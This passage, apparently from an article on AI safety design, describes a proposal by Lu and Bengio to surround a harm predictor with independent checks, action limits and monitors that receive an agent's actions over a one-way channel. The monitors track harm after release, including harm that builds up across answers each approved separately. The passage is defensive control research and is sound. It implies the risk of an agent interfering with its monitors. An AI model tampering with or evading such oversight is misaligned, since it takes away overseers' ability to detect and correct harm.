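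Lu and Bengio don't expect the predictor to be sufficient on its own, so they place it in a larger system with independent checks, limits on what an agent can do, and monitors. The monitors receive copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't interfere with them. They would track what happens after release, which the predictor's training has to exclude. They might detect damage caused by a series of answers even if each one had looked harmless and the guardrail had approved it.
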